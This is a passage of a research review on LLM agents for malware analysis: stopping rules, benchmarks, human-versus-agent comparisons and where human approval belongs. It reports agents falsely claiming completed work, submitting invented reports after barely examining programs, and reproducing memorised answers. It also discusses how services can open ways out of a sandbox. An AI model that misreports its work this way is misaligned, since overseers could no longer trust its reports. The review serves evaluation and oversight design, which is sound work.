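Radey and colleagues acknowledge that a scheme to trap an agent indefinitely "does not yet exist", though related attacks on other agents do. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that inflate an agent's token use by enlarging its context, returning huge tool outputs or causing errors that it keeps trying to fix. The paper's defence sets a firm limit on total input and output tokens across all model calls. The paper covers agents in general, so it doesn't show that any malware uses these methods.

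An agent can run forever without an attacker's help. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the source code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could keep calling a model or tool with no effective limit. Their scanner reported 74, and manual review confirmed 68 in 47 projects. The commonest kinds were:

- retries after an error, with no maximum (17 cases)
- repeated tool calls, with no maximum (16 cases)
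- conversations between agents, with no limit on turns (14 cases)

These are faults in the agents' own code, and the study excluded agents that make no progress for reasons that don't show in the source code. The study is therefore weak evidence of how often a malware analysis would stall. The scanner may also have missed cases, so the true rate of the fault could be higher than 47 out of 6,549.

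The study is most useful for explaining why limits fail. Popular agent frameworks already offer limits, but developers may leave them out or put them in the wrong place. Suppose each analysis is limited to 10 turns, but a reviewing agent restarts the analysis whenever it rejects a report. The system can still run forever unless a limit covers the whole loop, including the restarts.

### Agents that stop too soon

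Agents also stop before they have done the work. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) introduces AnalysisBench, a set of 35 tasks in which an agent has to install an analysis tool, prepare an open-source program and run the tool on it. Three existing agents decided for themselves when they had finished, while the researchers' own AnalysisAgent sent its evidence to a separate LLM judge before finishing. The researchers then checked the results by hand.

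| Agent and model | Agent reported success | Researchers confirmed success |
|---|---|---|
| RAG-Agent, GPT-5-mini | 98% | 6% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 57% |
| ExecutionAgent, Gemini-3-Flash | 86% | 77% |
| AnalysisAgent, Gemini-3-Flash | 97% | 94% |

The first column of percentages averages three runs and the second comes from one, but some of the gaps between them are very large. Some agents treated the task as complete when they had only displayed the tool's help page or run it on a toy example. Mini-SWE-Agent made the opposite mistake in one task. It completed the analysis and found three warnings, but treated the run as a failure because of an outdated status message.

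AnalysisAgent's judge uses the same model as the agent but receives only the evidence, not the agent's reasoning. In a separate test with DeepSeek-V3.2, removing the judge cut confirmed successes from 89% to 69%, while replacing it with a model from another company gave 80%. The 89% and 80% results differ by only three tasks in a single run, so they don't show that using the same model is better. The test suggests that a judge can help even when it uses the same model as the agent, if it receives the actual output.

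Shortening that output well mattered even more. AnalysisAgent keeps the beginning and end of a long log, plus any line that matches one of 70 known error patterns. With raw logs, confirmed successes fell to 51% because the important errors were hard to find.

The tasks involved ordinary software, not malware. With malware, more things can make an agent wrongly conclude that it has finished, such as a fake error or an early exit that looks harmless.

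### What each failure looks like in a log

Most of these failures leave signs that a controller or an analyst can look for.

| Failure | Signs in the log |
|---|---|
| Time check | The sample exits after a long pause but continues in a run without pauses |
| Sandbox check | The sample asks about hardware, language or date, then exits |
| Missing server | The sample keeps trying to connect, or connects and then does nothing |
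| Poor emulation | The program hangs or crashes at the same hardware request in every run |
| Unlimited loop | The same calls repeat, often with a growing message history |
| Time-wasting code | Each round uncovers more code but answers no open question |
| Stuck on an error | Similar errors follow one another despite attempted fixes |
| False completion | The last commands only display help, or the output file is empty or never mentions the sample |

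One sign rarely proves the cause. A sample that exits early may have finished its work, so the agent should change one condition, such as the length of the pause, and run the sample again.

Bouzenia and colleagues give figures for two of these patterns. Among failed runs, 33% had at least three compilation errors in a row, and 23% had at least five rejected claims of completion. They describe these numbers as observations, not tuned thresholds, but a controller could reasonably use them as early warnings. Failed runs took about four times as long as successful ones on average.

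### A stopping procedure

The controller should apply the stopping rules, because an agent that is stuck may not recognise it. One version, with numbers that a developer should adjust after testing, looks like this:

```
before each round:
    if the money, time or round limit is reached:   hand over
    if 8 rounds have produced no new evidence:      hand over
    if 3 attempts at one obstacle have failed:      block that approach

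when the agent claims to have finished:
    if the evidence answers the question:           stop
    if this is the third rejected claim:            hand over
    otherwise:                                      continue
```

A run needs limits on money, time and rounds, since a few calls with huge inputs can be expensive and a single hung command can run all night. AnalysisBench allowed $2, five hours and 120 rounds per task, while r2ai's developers recommend 15 rounds for one question. The totals must include every agent, retry and restart. Tighter limits save money on failures, but they also end some runs that would have succeeded.

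**New evidence.** ABLE's test for success is a good starting point. It requires that the intervention took effect and that the sandbox recorded something absent from the baseline. For a wider analysis, the new fact should also help answer one of the questions set at the start. Otherwise, each of the 1,000 layers of encryption would count as a discovery. The same string from a second tool is not new evidence, and neither is a new summary of old results.

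**Repeated attempts.** The controller should count attempts at an obstacle rather than repeats of the same command, because an agent can vary the command slightly each time. Three attempts is a reasonable starting limit. In ABLE, the second attempt added 65 successes across all combinations and the third added only 13. After three failed attempts, the agent should try a different approach, such as a scripted run instead of another live debugging session.

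**Handover.** When the run stops without an answer, a person needs to know what the agent tried. A handover for the invented sample might look like this:

```
Question:     what does the sample send after it connects?
Status:       unfinished, 8 rounds without new evidence
Established:  address is update.example.net (record 21)
Tried:        live debugging: sample exited at the time check
              scripted run: sample connected, received no reply
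              simulated server: sample rejected a blank reply
Not tried:    finding the expected reply in the code
Used:         34 of 60 rounds, $3.10 of $5, 50 minutes of 2 hours
Machine:      "lab-2", simulated network only, snapshot saved 14:05
```

The controller can fill in most of the handover from the log, and the agent may suggest what to try next. In a fully autonomous design, the handover ends the run, and the person can start another with a new plan or a larger budget.

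The status matters most if another system reads the result automatically. An unfinished analysis must not appear as "no malicious behaviour found", because a sample could then pass inspection just by taking too long to analyse.

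## What the comparisons between people, teams and agents show

Handing an unfinished analysis to a person helps only if that person can do something the agent couldn't. The most direct evidence comes from two studies, one of people and one of agents, that used the same pair of small programs. A third study compared two versions of PentestGPT. None of the three changed a person's role while keeping everything else the same.

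### 48 people, with and without an LLM

In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues observed 48 people reverse-engineering two programs for a total of 109 hours. Half called themselves experts and half novices. Each person analysed both programs in IDA Pro, with an LLM's help on one of them, chosen at random. They could use the LLM through a chat window or menu commands that, for example, summarised a function, renamed its variables or looked for vulnerabilities. The sessions took place in 2024 and 2025, with GPT-4o as the default model.

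The programs, RPC and Secrets, each had 26 functions and fewer than 500 lines of code. Participants had to explain how an outsider could read a protected file. In Secrets, an encrypted file manager, they had to notice that one command can open files in other users' folders, use that command to obtain a hash of the administrator's key, and realise that the key depends on only two bytes. A computer can try all 65,536 possible keys almost instantly.

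Two researchers then scored each written solution. They gave one point for each of seven facts it mentioned, such as the name of an encryption algorithm, and an eighth point if it was fully correct. Basque and colleagues divided the score by the time taken to get what they call the understanding rate.

With the LLM, the novices' average rate rose from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute, a gain of about 98% before rounding. The experts' rate rose only slightly, and the difference was not statistically significant. (The paper elsewhere gives the novices' unaided rate as 0.06, but the scores printed next to that figure match the averages for all sessions, so it probably includes the sessions with an LLM.)

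A doubled rate means that a beginner with an LLM could get through this kind of work much faster. It doesn't mean that novices understood twice as much, because finding the same facts in half the time would also double the rate.

The experts gained little overall from using an LLM, but the effect varied widely between functions. With the LLM, they spent less than half the time on several standard algorithms, such as Base64 decoding, but more than three times as long on two functions with custom code. Basque and colleagues conclude that the experts redistributed their effort without speeding up overall.

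### Where the LLM did harm

Three participants reported a nonexistent buffer overflow in RPC, a flaw that lets a program write past the end of a block of memory. The LLM had suggested it to each of them when they asked for vulnerabilities, and each then spent at least 231% more time than average on the function concerned. Participants who used the vulnerability search more often tended to score lower. Some may have turned to it because they were already stuck, so the correlation doesn't prove that the search lowered their scores.

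Basque and colleagues found at least one misunderstanding in 20 of the 96 written solutions, half of them produced with an LLM's help and half without. But only LLM users described something that did not exist.

How people used the LLM mattered more than how often they used it. Nine of the ten best performers with an LLM asked all their questions about a function the first time they opened it. Only two other participants did this. The worst performers asked twice as many questions per function as the best, and used the LLM more on long functions.

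People who renamed more functions and variables by hand tended to understand the program better, but names supplied by the LLM showed no such link. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name forces an analyst to decide what the code does. If so, an analyst who leaves all the naming to an agent may be less prepared to judge what it proposes next.

### Agents on the same programs

In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave RPC and Secrets to nine models working without human help. Each model had the same 61 IDA Pro tools and a prompt that suggested no strategy, and analysed each program five times. As in the earlier study, the models had no debugger and could not run the programs.

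GPT-5.1 graded the agents' written solutions against the original seven facts. It comes from the same company as one of the best-scoring models, which could have biased the results. However, when three people independently checked 200 of its decisions, it matched their consensus 94.5% of the time.

The human reference group was the ten participants with the highest understanding rates on each program. The table shows average scores out of seven.

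| People or model | RPC | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Five other open-weight models | 0.0 to 3.6 | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Bottom ten people | 1.7 | 0.7 |

The three best models were also much faster, averaging 10.5 minutes on RPC and 11.1 on Secrets, compared with 75 and 47 minutes for the top ten people.

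The ten people in the reference group were good, but they were not necessarily the ten who understood the most, because Doria and colleagues selected them by points per minute. A slow analyst with a perfect score could have been left out. The ranking also covered all 48 participants, half of whom had an LLM's help on any given program, so the top ten may include some assisted analysts.

### Showing that an agent is not much worse

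Basque and colleagues found no significant difference between novices with an LLM and experts, and concluded from this that the novices had reached expert rates. The two groups may be alike, but the study may also have been too small to tell them apart.

Doria and colleagues therefore used a non-inferiority test, which starts from the opposite assumption. It presumes that the agent is at least one point worse than the top ten people and drops that presumption only if the data make it implausible:

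```
D = agent's average score - top ten people's average score

starting assumption:   D is -1 or lower
agent is non-inferior: if the 95% lower bound on D is above -1
```

The lower bound allows for chance differences between runs and between people. For GPT-5.5 Pro on RPC, D is 0.1 and the lower bound, calculated from the published averages and spreads, is about −0.3, so the agent passes comfortably. After a correction for the number of tests, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 passed on both programs, and the other six models did not.

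The researchers also tested GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro together as a "frontier" group:

| Program | D | Lower bound | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPC | −1.50 | −2.21 | No |
| Secrets | −0.43 | −0.92 | Yes, narrowly |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest of the three, lowered the average. A model's own results are therefore a better guide to choosing an agent than the results for its class.

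Whether a result counts as "non-inferior" depends on the margin. The one-point margin is a seventh of the scale, and an answer that falls one point short could be missing the fact that matters most. With a margin of half a point, the frontier group would have failed the non-inferiority test on Secrets too.

Five runs also show only how consistently a model handles one program. They are little evidence of how it would do on others, and the study used only two programs. The source code of both was public before some of the models finished training, so Doria and colleagues can't rule out that a model had seen it.

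### Finished reports with nothing behind them

Of the 90 agent runs in this experiment, 17 scored zero. In 12 of those, the agent submitted a complete written solution after at most two useful tool calls. It had barely looked at the program, so its claims were invented. All 12 runs came from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

In a human-in-the-loop design, an executor would probably notice that the LLM had made almost no requests before giving its conclusions, whereas in a fully autonomous design the reader may see only the report. A controller could reject these reports by counting the tool calls behind them, but this check would miss the other zero-score runs, in which the agents used their tools and still got no useful information.

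Strong agents created a different problem for anyone who has to check their work. On RPC, 82% of a typical strong agent's moves were to a function that neither called the current one nor was called by it, compared with 7% for the best people. The agent seldom returned to a function, whereas people did so constantly. Agents and people saw about the same share of the code. The best-performing agents never renamed a function or added a comment, although they had tools for both, so an analyst who takes over from one gets its report and log but not the labelled code that a colleague would leave.

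### Programs that don't fit in the context

The agents fetch nearly everything, which works well on 26 functions. To see how far this approach could extend, Doria and colleagues decompiled 4,000 ordinary Windows and Linux programs and counted the tokens. The decompiled code alone would fill a million-token context for 1.9% of Linux system programs and 39.1% of Windows applications, with the other two groups in between. Disassembly, which lists the machine instructions, takes about twice as much space as decompiled code.

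These percentages measure only size, so they don't show how well an agent understands a program. An agent may misread a program that fits in its context, or learn all it needs from a small part of one that doesn't. Limited context also doesn't explain the failures on RPC and Secrets, where no model used more than 14.1% of its available context on average.

The way an agent gets the code can matter as much as the amount. Gemma 4 31B, which can run on a single GPU, scored a mediocre 3.2 on RPC when it had to fetch code through tools. With the whole decompiled program in its prompt instead, it scored a nearly perfect 6.8 and passed the non-inferiority test. It showed no similar improvement on Secrets. Still, the change on RPC means that we can learn little about two models by comparing agents whose tools also differ.

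### Two generations of PentestGPT

That problem affects the comparison by Lovelace and colleagues, who ran the older PentestGPT with Kimi K2.5 and the autonomous version with Claude Opus 4.8. They also drew up a checklist of 14 sub-tasks for two of the three target machines.

| Target | Older version with a human executor | Autonomous version |
|---|---|---|
| Metasploitable 2 | Solved 5 of 5 trials | Solved 3 of 3 |
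| Bob | Solved 0 of 1, completed 7 of 14 sub-tasks | Solved 3 of 3, completed all sub-tasks |
| Tr0ll | Solved 0 of 2, completed 9 and 7 of 14 sub-tasks | Solved 3 of 3, completed all sub-tasks |

The autonomous version was also faster. On Bob it took 27 minutes in total, while the older version spent 156 minutes on the LLM's reasoning, not counting the time the person spent running commands.

The model, the surrounding software, the memory and the level of autonomy all changed together, as Lovelace and colleagues stress, so the table does not establish that the person was holding the system back. The experiment also does not measure the value of human oversight, because the person only carried out instructions.

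The perfect record excludes trials that ended because the software crashed, the model's provider refused a request, or the agent reached its decision limit while still making progress. Excluding them is reasonable when measuring how well an agent reasons, but anyone who deploys one has to deal with those interruptions. All three machines also have published solutions, which the models may have seen in training.

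Running Kimi K2.5 in the autonomous version, or Claude in the older one, would have separated some of these causes. As a step in that direction, Lovelace and colleagues propose running several models through the same autonomous system on a target with no published solution.

### Where agents get stuck

*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens before an agent fails. The study tested nine models from the Claude and GPT-5 families on 88 reverse-engineering challenges, all with the same agent system. These agents could run the programs and attach a debugger, unlike the agents that analysed RPC and Secrets. The study had no human comparison group.

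Reveree divides each run into eight stages, from identifying the file to producing the flag. Ordinary code checks the stages that leave a clear trace, such as starting a disassembler. An LLM judge assesses the stages that require understanding. It is not told whether the run succeeded, and it must cite evidence from the log. The judge agreed with a human expert on 88% of 60 decisions, and when they disagreed, the judge was usually stricter.

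On the harder group of challenges, solved and failed runs separated at a clear point:

| Stage reached | Solved runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Disassembled or decompiled the program | 64% | 82% |
| Understood the relevant branching | 54% | 54% |
| Recognised the core algorithm | 76% | 46% |
| Worked out what a correct input must satisfy | 49% | 19% |
| Built a program to find the answer | 81% | 54% |

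The failed runs usually reached readable code but often did not work out what its central part did. An analyst who recognises the algorithm could perhaps help such a run continue with one sentence. The study didn't test this, so it shows where an analyst might help but not how much.

More resources helped little. When Benkraouda and colleagues reran failures with a larger budget, more rounds or an instruction not to give up, only 10% to 15% were solved. They didn't rerun failures with the original settings, so some of these successes might have come simply from trying again. Lovelace and colleagues saw a similar result on the longer target that the autonomous PentestGPT never broke into. All three runs, this time with Claude Opus 5, used up their 60 decisions, and two ended without a recorded attempt at exploitation.

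Being able to run the program didn't guarantee progress either. Successful runs in Reveree tended to move from reading code to writing a program that solved the challenge. Failed runs repeated commands and spent a larger share of their actions on running or debugging the sample. Agents may do this because they are stuck, so the pattern doesn't mean that dynamic analysis is harmful.

Some of the successes came from memory. Claude Opus 4.7 produced 7.4% of the flags for the easier challenges exactly when given only the descriptions, without the files. No model produced any of the harder challenges' flags this way. When the researchers renamed the harder challenges that GPT-5 had solved, it solved only 70% of them again. That drop probably overstates its reliance on familiar names, because the test included only challenges GPT-5 had already solved once, so its success rate could only stay the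 same or fall.

### An autonomous agent on a real backlog

Project Ire, a Microsoft prototype, uses LLMs and reverse-engineering tools to decide whether a file is malicious. It shows how results can differ when the files are hard and nobody has chosen them for an experiment. On a public set of Windows drivers, Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* reports a precision of 0.98 (the share of flagged files that are malicious) and a recall of 0.83 (the share of malicious files that the system flags).

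Microsoft also tried Ire on nearly 4,000 files that its automated systems could not classify and that were waiting for an expert. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), precision was still 0.89, but recall fell to 0.26, and Ire wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless files. The Hacker News (2025) confused precision with recall when it reported that Ire correctly classified nearly nine out of ten malicious files, since Ire found only about one in four of them.

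Together, the published rates imply roughly these numbers:

```
malicious files:   2,200, of which Ire flagged 580 and missed 1,620
harmless files:    1,800, of which Ire flagged 70
```

About half of the files that Ire did not flag were therefore malicious. An analyst could give considerable weight to a flag, but the lack of one would be almost no evidence that a file was safe, so more than 3,300 files would still need expert review.

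Microsoft says Ire was the company's first reverse engineer, human or machine, to build a case strong enough to justify automatically blocking one particular piece of malware from an advanced hacking group. But Ire also relies on earlier human work. According to TechRepublic's *Project Ire*, it checks its findings against logs that human specialists have already reviewed.

In August 2025, Microsoft said it would use the prototype in its Defender security division under the name Binary Analyzer, according to The Hacker News. The results are more than a year old, and a newer model might find many more of the malicious files.

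### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares people and agents under controlled conditions on programs that both can run. In the study of people, Basque and colleagues excluded a participant who had used dynamic analysis. They also left out program features that can't easily be understood by reading, such as code that rewrites itself. Static analysis is therefore enough for RPC and Secrets.

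| Study | Who did the work | Could they run the program? | What changed between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque and colleagues | People | No | Whether an LLM helped |
| Doria and colleagues | Agents, compared with the same people | No | Person or agent, and the model |
| Lovelace and colleagues | Agents, one with a human executor | Yes | Nearly everything |
| Benkraouda and colleagues | Agents | Yes | Model, prompt and settings |

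A study by Tang and colleagues, cited by Doria and colleagues, compares agents with human teams in a live capture-the-flag contest. Contests are more realistic, but teams usually choose their own tools and working methods, so it is hard to tell why one of them won.

Hybrid analysis could shift the results in favour of either agents or people. Agents might improve more than people do, because a debugger lets them test guesses that they could otherwise only support by argument. But running a sample also introduces time checks, misleading early exits and the risk of infection, all of which experienced analysts have dealt with before.

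### A fair test

A fair test would use the same model, tools and samples, and change only what the person is allowed to do.

| Version | What the person may do during the run | What a difference from the autonomous version would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Nothing | |
| Executor | Run each command as written and return the output | The effect of delay and typing mistakes |
| Approver | Allow or refuse a command, or edit it to make it safe | The effect of checking commands |
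| Guide | Change the plan at any point, while software runs the commands | The effect of direction |

The approver must not use an edit to give the agent hints. Otherwise, an improvement that came from guidance would appear to come from approval. Another group that combines approval and guidance would show whether one person can do both well at once.

The samples should be new, harmless programs with no published solutions. The purpose of some should be clear only when they run, as in a version of the invented sample that builds its key from the computer's name. Others should contain time checks or misleading text, and some should not imitate malware at all, because an agent that calls everything malicious would otherwise get a perfect score. If a sample exits early because a person took too long, the results should count that against the design.

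Each participant could analyse several samples in random order, using a different version of the system for each. Participants would remember a program they had already analysed, so the researchers would have to rotate the samples among the versions. They should also recruit both novices and experts and report their results separately, because an LLM affected the two groups so differently in the earlier study.

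To measure correctness, graders could award points for established facts about each sample, as Basque and colleagues did, without knowing which version of the system produced the report. They should count false claims separately. The original scoring deducted no points for these, so a report could include the nonexistent buffer overflow and still get full marks.

To measure unsafe actions, the researchers should run every version on disposable machines with no outside connection. One machine could stand in for the analyst's own laptop, so that starting a sample there counts as unsafe but harms nobody. The researchers should record what the model proposes separately from what runs.

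Dangerous proposals may be rare, and a group can have a clean record by luck. If 30 runs produce no unsafe action, the true rate could still be nearly 10%:

```
chance of no unsafe action in 30 runs at a rate of 9.5%:   0.905^30 = about 5%
```

Bringing that limit down to 1% would take about 300 clean runs. An option that needs fewer runs is to plant the same dangerous commands at the same points in every version, as Anthropic did with its coding testers, and count how many are executed. That measures how well each design stops a bad command, but not how often the model would propose one.

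Comparisons need to measure total time and the time a person spends working separately. Suppose an autonomous run takes 11 minutes and an analyst then spends 25 minutes checking the report, while a run with an approver takes 40 minutes and needs only 10 minutes of checking. The autonomous design takes 36 minutes in total, 25 of which are a person's work. The supervised design takes 50 minutes and may occupy a person for all of them. A comparison that left out the final check would make the autonomous design appear to need no labour.

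Before the test begins, the researchers should decide how large a loss in correctness they would accept to save time, and then use that margin in a non-inferiority test. They should also prioritise testing more programs over repeating runs on each one, because fifty runs on two programs would give a very precise result that may not hold for other programs.

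## Deciding which steps need a person

Nobody has published a test like that, so anyone who builds or buys a hybrid analysis agent has to use their own judgement about how much to leave to the agent. Radey and colleagues favour leaving everything to it. They write that the end goal of such systems is "to remove human dependency" and assume that other researchers share this goal. They say that keeping a person involved slows the work and limits what the model can do, but provides security and guidance. Many analysts would add that it also means somebody takes responsibility for the verdict.

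### Does the person hold the agent back?

Having a person handle every command adds time. The best-known claims about how much come from Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, most of whom work for Alias Robotics, which develops an automated framework called CAI. They report that CAI finished a set of reverse-engineering challenges in nine minutes, 774 times as fast as people, who took 4.8 days. Across all 54 challenges, they report that CAI was 11 times as fast, but it was slower than people at cryptography and at exploiting flaws in compiled programs.

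The human times look odd, though, because people took almost ten days in total over the "very easy" challenges and less than ten hours over the "hard" ones. The groups may differ in size, but that can't easily explain why the easier challenges took 25 times as long. The human times probably include time not spent working, so 774 is a poor guide to the labour an agent saves.

These figures also compare an agent with people working alone, so they can't show whether a person limits the model. An executor can only slow the agent down, but a guide could make it better or worse.

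### Does the person make it better or safer?

Guidance, such as steering an agent away from an unimportant part of the program, works only if the person notices something the agent has missed. The three best models that Doria and colleagues tested roughly matched the top ten people, so a typical analyst who corrected one of them might well have made its answer worse. But seeing that an agent has produced nothing in three hours takes less expertise than understanding the code. Even an analyst who reads code less well than the agent can set the questions, limit the budget and ask for a change of approach.

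The security benefit of involving a person is also limited. Most of the testers in Anthropic's coding experiment approved dangerous commands, although Radey and colleagues say that agents, unlike human experts, can be tricked into running malicious code. Rahul Dev T Y and Nath credit the person in PentestGPT with reducing unsafe execution, but they still call its control over tool calls weak. They say that both PentestGPT and HackSynth, which has no person, run commands whose effect is unclear beforehand. They assessed published designs and did not test attacks, so their assessment can't show how much the person helped.

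Responsibility is a separate reason to involve a person, and it applies even if the person is no more accurate than the agent. In *Using AI Agents to Analyze Malware on REMnux*, Zeltser has the analyst frame the questions, validate the findings and judge what matters. If a company blocks a customer's program by mistake, somebody has to explain the decision and correct it, and an agent can't be held responsible for either. This is a good reason to have a person sign a verdict, but only if that person has examined the evidence, because a signature alone assigns blame without reducing the risk.

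Automation can also make the person's remaining job harder. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, warned that automating industrial processes may expand problems with human operators rather than eliminate them. She discussed the usual arrangement, in which the operator stays responsible for abnormal conditions. An analyst who sees only the samples the agent failed to analyse similarly has to handle the hardest cases with little practice. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues draw a comparison with aviation and medicine, where people must stay competent to take over systems they rarely control.

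The arguments for and against human approval each hold for some steps but not others. Waiting for approval slows the agent down, which is a good enough reason to let it decompile a function without asking, but not to let it connect malware to the internet.

### Automating each function to a different degree

A general model of this idea is much older than LLM agents. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separate four functions and let a designer automate each one to a different degree. With the invented sample, they look like this:

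| Function | Example from the invented sample | A reasonable degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Decompile the main function, read memory after decryption | High |
| Analysing it | Work out that the early exit depends on a time check | High, with the evidence attached |
| Deciding what to do | Choose whether to let the sample contact its server | Low: the agent recommends, a person decides |
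| Acting | Open the connection for ten minutes, then close it | High, once a person has decided |

Human involvement can also be partial. For the decision about the server, the agent could list the options without ranking them, recommend one, go ahead unless somebody objects within five minutes, or go ahead and report it afterwards. The label "human-in-the-loop" would fit at least the first two, and some vendors would apply it to the third.

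Parasuraman and colleagues judge a design first by its effects on the people in it: their workload, their awareness of the situation, their tendency to trust the machine too much, and the loss of their skills. They consider reliability and the harm from a wrong action second. That order is useful here because handing all the reading to an agent reduces the analyst's workload but also affects later decisions, which is easier to miss. The analyst reaches the question about the server without having read the code, so the agent has to supply what the analyst would have learned by reading it, such as which function builds the message and what the message contains.

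Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe the field's history as a move from "AI-guided humans to human-guided AI". Across three systems, the person's role changes from actor to operator to supervisor. In PentestGPT, the LLM advised and the person acted. In CAI, agents act and human oversight is optional. In their newest system, G-CTR, a game-theory algorithm calculates promising lines of attack and defence and adds a summary to the agent's prompt.

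In G-CTR, "human-guided" means that an algorithm imitates how experts weigh up an opponent's moves, not that a person watches the run. Its reported success rate in 44 penetration tests, 42.9% compared with 20.0% without the algorithm, therefore does not measure the value of a live supervisor. In *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence*, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues warn that an organisation which mistakes automation for autonomy may cut oversight just when it needs it most. They regard delegated decision-making as out of scope for real incident response.

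### Three questions at each stage

A developer can decide where to put the person by asking three questions about each kind of action. Can the laboratory undo it? Does it reach outside the sandbox? Can the available reviewer judge it? The answers lead to a simple rule:

```
if the lab can undo the action and it stays inside the sandbox:
    run it and log it
otherwise, if the reviewer can judge it:
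    ask the reviewer
otherwise:
    refuse it, or find a reviewer who can judge it
```

The last line matters because approval by somebody who can't judge the action looks like a check in the log and isn't one. For the five main stages of an analysis, the answers are usually these:

| Stage | Can the lab undo it? | Does it reach outside? | Can the reviewer judge it? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
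| Static reading | Nothing to undo | Only text sent to an outside LLM provider | Yes, but there is little to judge | The agent, after a person has chosen the provider |
| Running the sample | Yes, from a snapshot | No, if a test has just confirmed the isolation | The machine, yes; the sample's behaviour, no | The controller checks the machine, then the agent proceeds |
| Allowing network access | No | Yes | Yes, if the request gives the destination, content and duration | A person, each time |
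| Changing the sandbox | Inside the machine, yes; at its boundary, not always | It may open a way out | Only somebody who knows the laboratory's network | The agent inside; the person who maintains the laboratory at the boundary |
| Publishing a verdict | The report, yes; what people did because of it, no | Yes | An experienced analyst with the evidence | A person, unless a tested policy covers the case |

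During static reading, the agent often writes and runs small programs, for example to decrypt text. Running such a program is an action, even though nobody has started the sample, so it should run in the sandbox under the same rule as the sample.

Some changes to the sandbox, such as setting the clock back or giving the machine a victim's computer name, affect only the disposable machine, and restoring the snapshot reverses them. Others, such as adding a shared folder, a second network adapter or a new package server, change what the machine can reach. A useful service can easily become a way out of the sandbox, as OpenAI's package server did, and a malware analyst who has never seen the network diagram couldn't be expected to notice.

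### The invented sample, stage by stage

The analyst first sets a question (what does this program send, and to whom?) and chooses an LLM provider that may receive text from the file. The agent then decompiles the main function and finds the decryption routine, the time check and the connection, with no human approval at any step.

Next, the agent proposes a debugger script that stops the sample after decryption and prints the address. The controller confirms that the machine is disposable, the snapshot exists and no outside address responds. The agent runs the script and gets `update.example.net`. If the script is faulty and the sample exits, the agent can restore the snapshot and try again without asking a person.

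The agent's next step is to observe how the sample communicates with the server. It can build and try a simulated server without asking a person, because that server stays inside the sandbox. If the sample rejects every simulated reply, the agent asks to contact the real server for ten minutes, and that request goes to a person.

Before approving a connection, the analyst has to weigh effects that restoring a snapshot can't undo. The connection would reveal to whoever runs the server that somebody is examining the sample, and the sample might send out data, attack a third party or download another program. But the server's reply may be the only way to learn what the sample does next. A competent analyst can judge the request if it names a single destination and shows the message that the sample will send. If the agent can only say that the message is encrypted, the analyst doesn't have enough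 to judge the request, and the agent should first recover the message from memory.

Suppose the agent also asks for a shared folder so it can copy out a file the sample created. This request goes to the person who maintains the laboratory, who might offer a one-way transfer instead.

Finally, the agent drafts a verdict that the program is malicious because it hides an address and tries to detect debuggers. An experienced analyst should question this, because some legitimate programs do both, for instance to protect a licence check. The evidence so far supports "contacts a hidden server and resists debugging", but calling the program malicious would take further evidence, such as what it sends or receives. A reviewer can make that correction in a minute or two, and approving commands one by one would not have led to it.

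The whole analysis needed a person's decision three times after it began: for the connection, for the folder and for the verdict.

### What approvals cost in time

The average RPC times that Doria and colleagues measured for the three best models and the top ten people allow a rough estimate of what would happen if a person approved everything. If an agent makes 26 tool calls and each approval takes 20 seconds, the times are:

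```
agent alone:          628 s                       = 10.5 minutes
approve 26 calls:     628 + (26 x 20) = 1,148 s   = 19.1 minutes
approve 3 calls:      628 + (3 x 20)  =   688 s   = 11.5 minutes
top ten people:       4,498 s                     = 75.0 minutes
```

The agent is 7.2 times as fast as the people when it works alone. It would be 6.5 times as fast with three approvals and 3.9 times as fast if a person approved every call. The delay is therefore a fairly strong argument against requiring approval for every call, but a weak one against involving a person at all.

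The 20 seconds in this estimate is invented. The 26 calls is an average across both programs, not just RPC, and across a slightly different group of models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Kimi K3. The estimate also assumes that approvals never change what the agent does next and that the approver is sitting at the screen.

That last assumption matters most. An agent working at this pace would interrupt the approver about every 24 seconds, which leaves no time for other work. If the approver does do other work and answers late, the advantage soon disappears:

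```
(4,498 - 628) / 26 = about 149 seconds per call
```

An agent that needs 26 approvals would be slower than a top analyst working alone if the wait for each averaged more than two and a half minutes. With only three approvals, it would finish in about 25 minutes even if each took five minutes.

In this experiment, which involved only static analysis, the 26 approvals would also have added almost no safety, because nearly all the agents' requests were to read something.

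### When a review pays for itself

Time is only one side of the decision. A review is worth having when it prevents more loss, on average, than it costs:

```
chance of harm x share of harmful actions caught x loss > cost of review
```

Suppose an action has a 1% chance of doing harm, a careful reviewer catches 70% of harmful actions, and a review costs $15 (15 minutes at $60 an hour). These numbers and the losses below are invented.

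| | Analyst's working machine | Disposable machine |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if harm occurs | $20,000 | $50 |
| Average loss that review prevents | 0.01 × 0.70 × $20,000 = $140 | 0.01 × 0.70 × $50 = $0.35 |
| Cost of review | $15 | $15 |
| Worth reviewing? | Yes | No |

With these numbers, review saves more than it costs once the loss it could prevent exceeds about $2,140. In the disposable machine, the same review costs more than 40 times what it saves.

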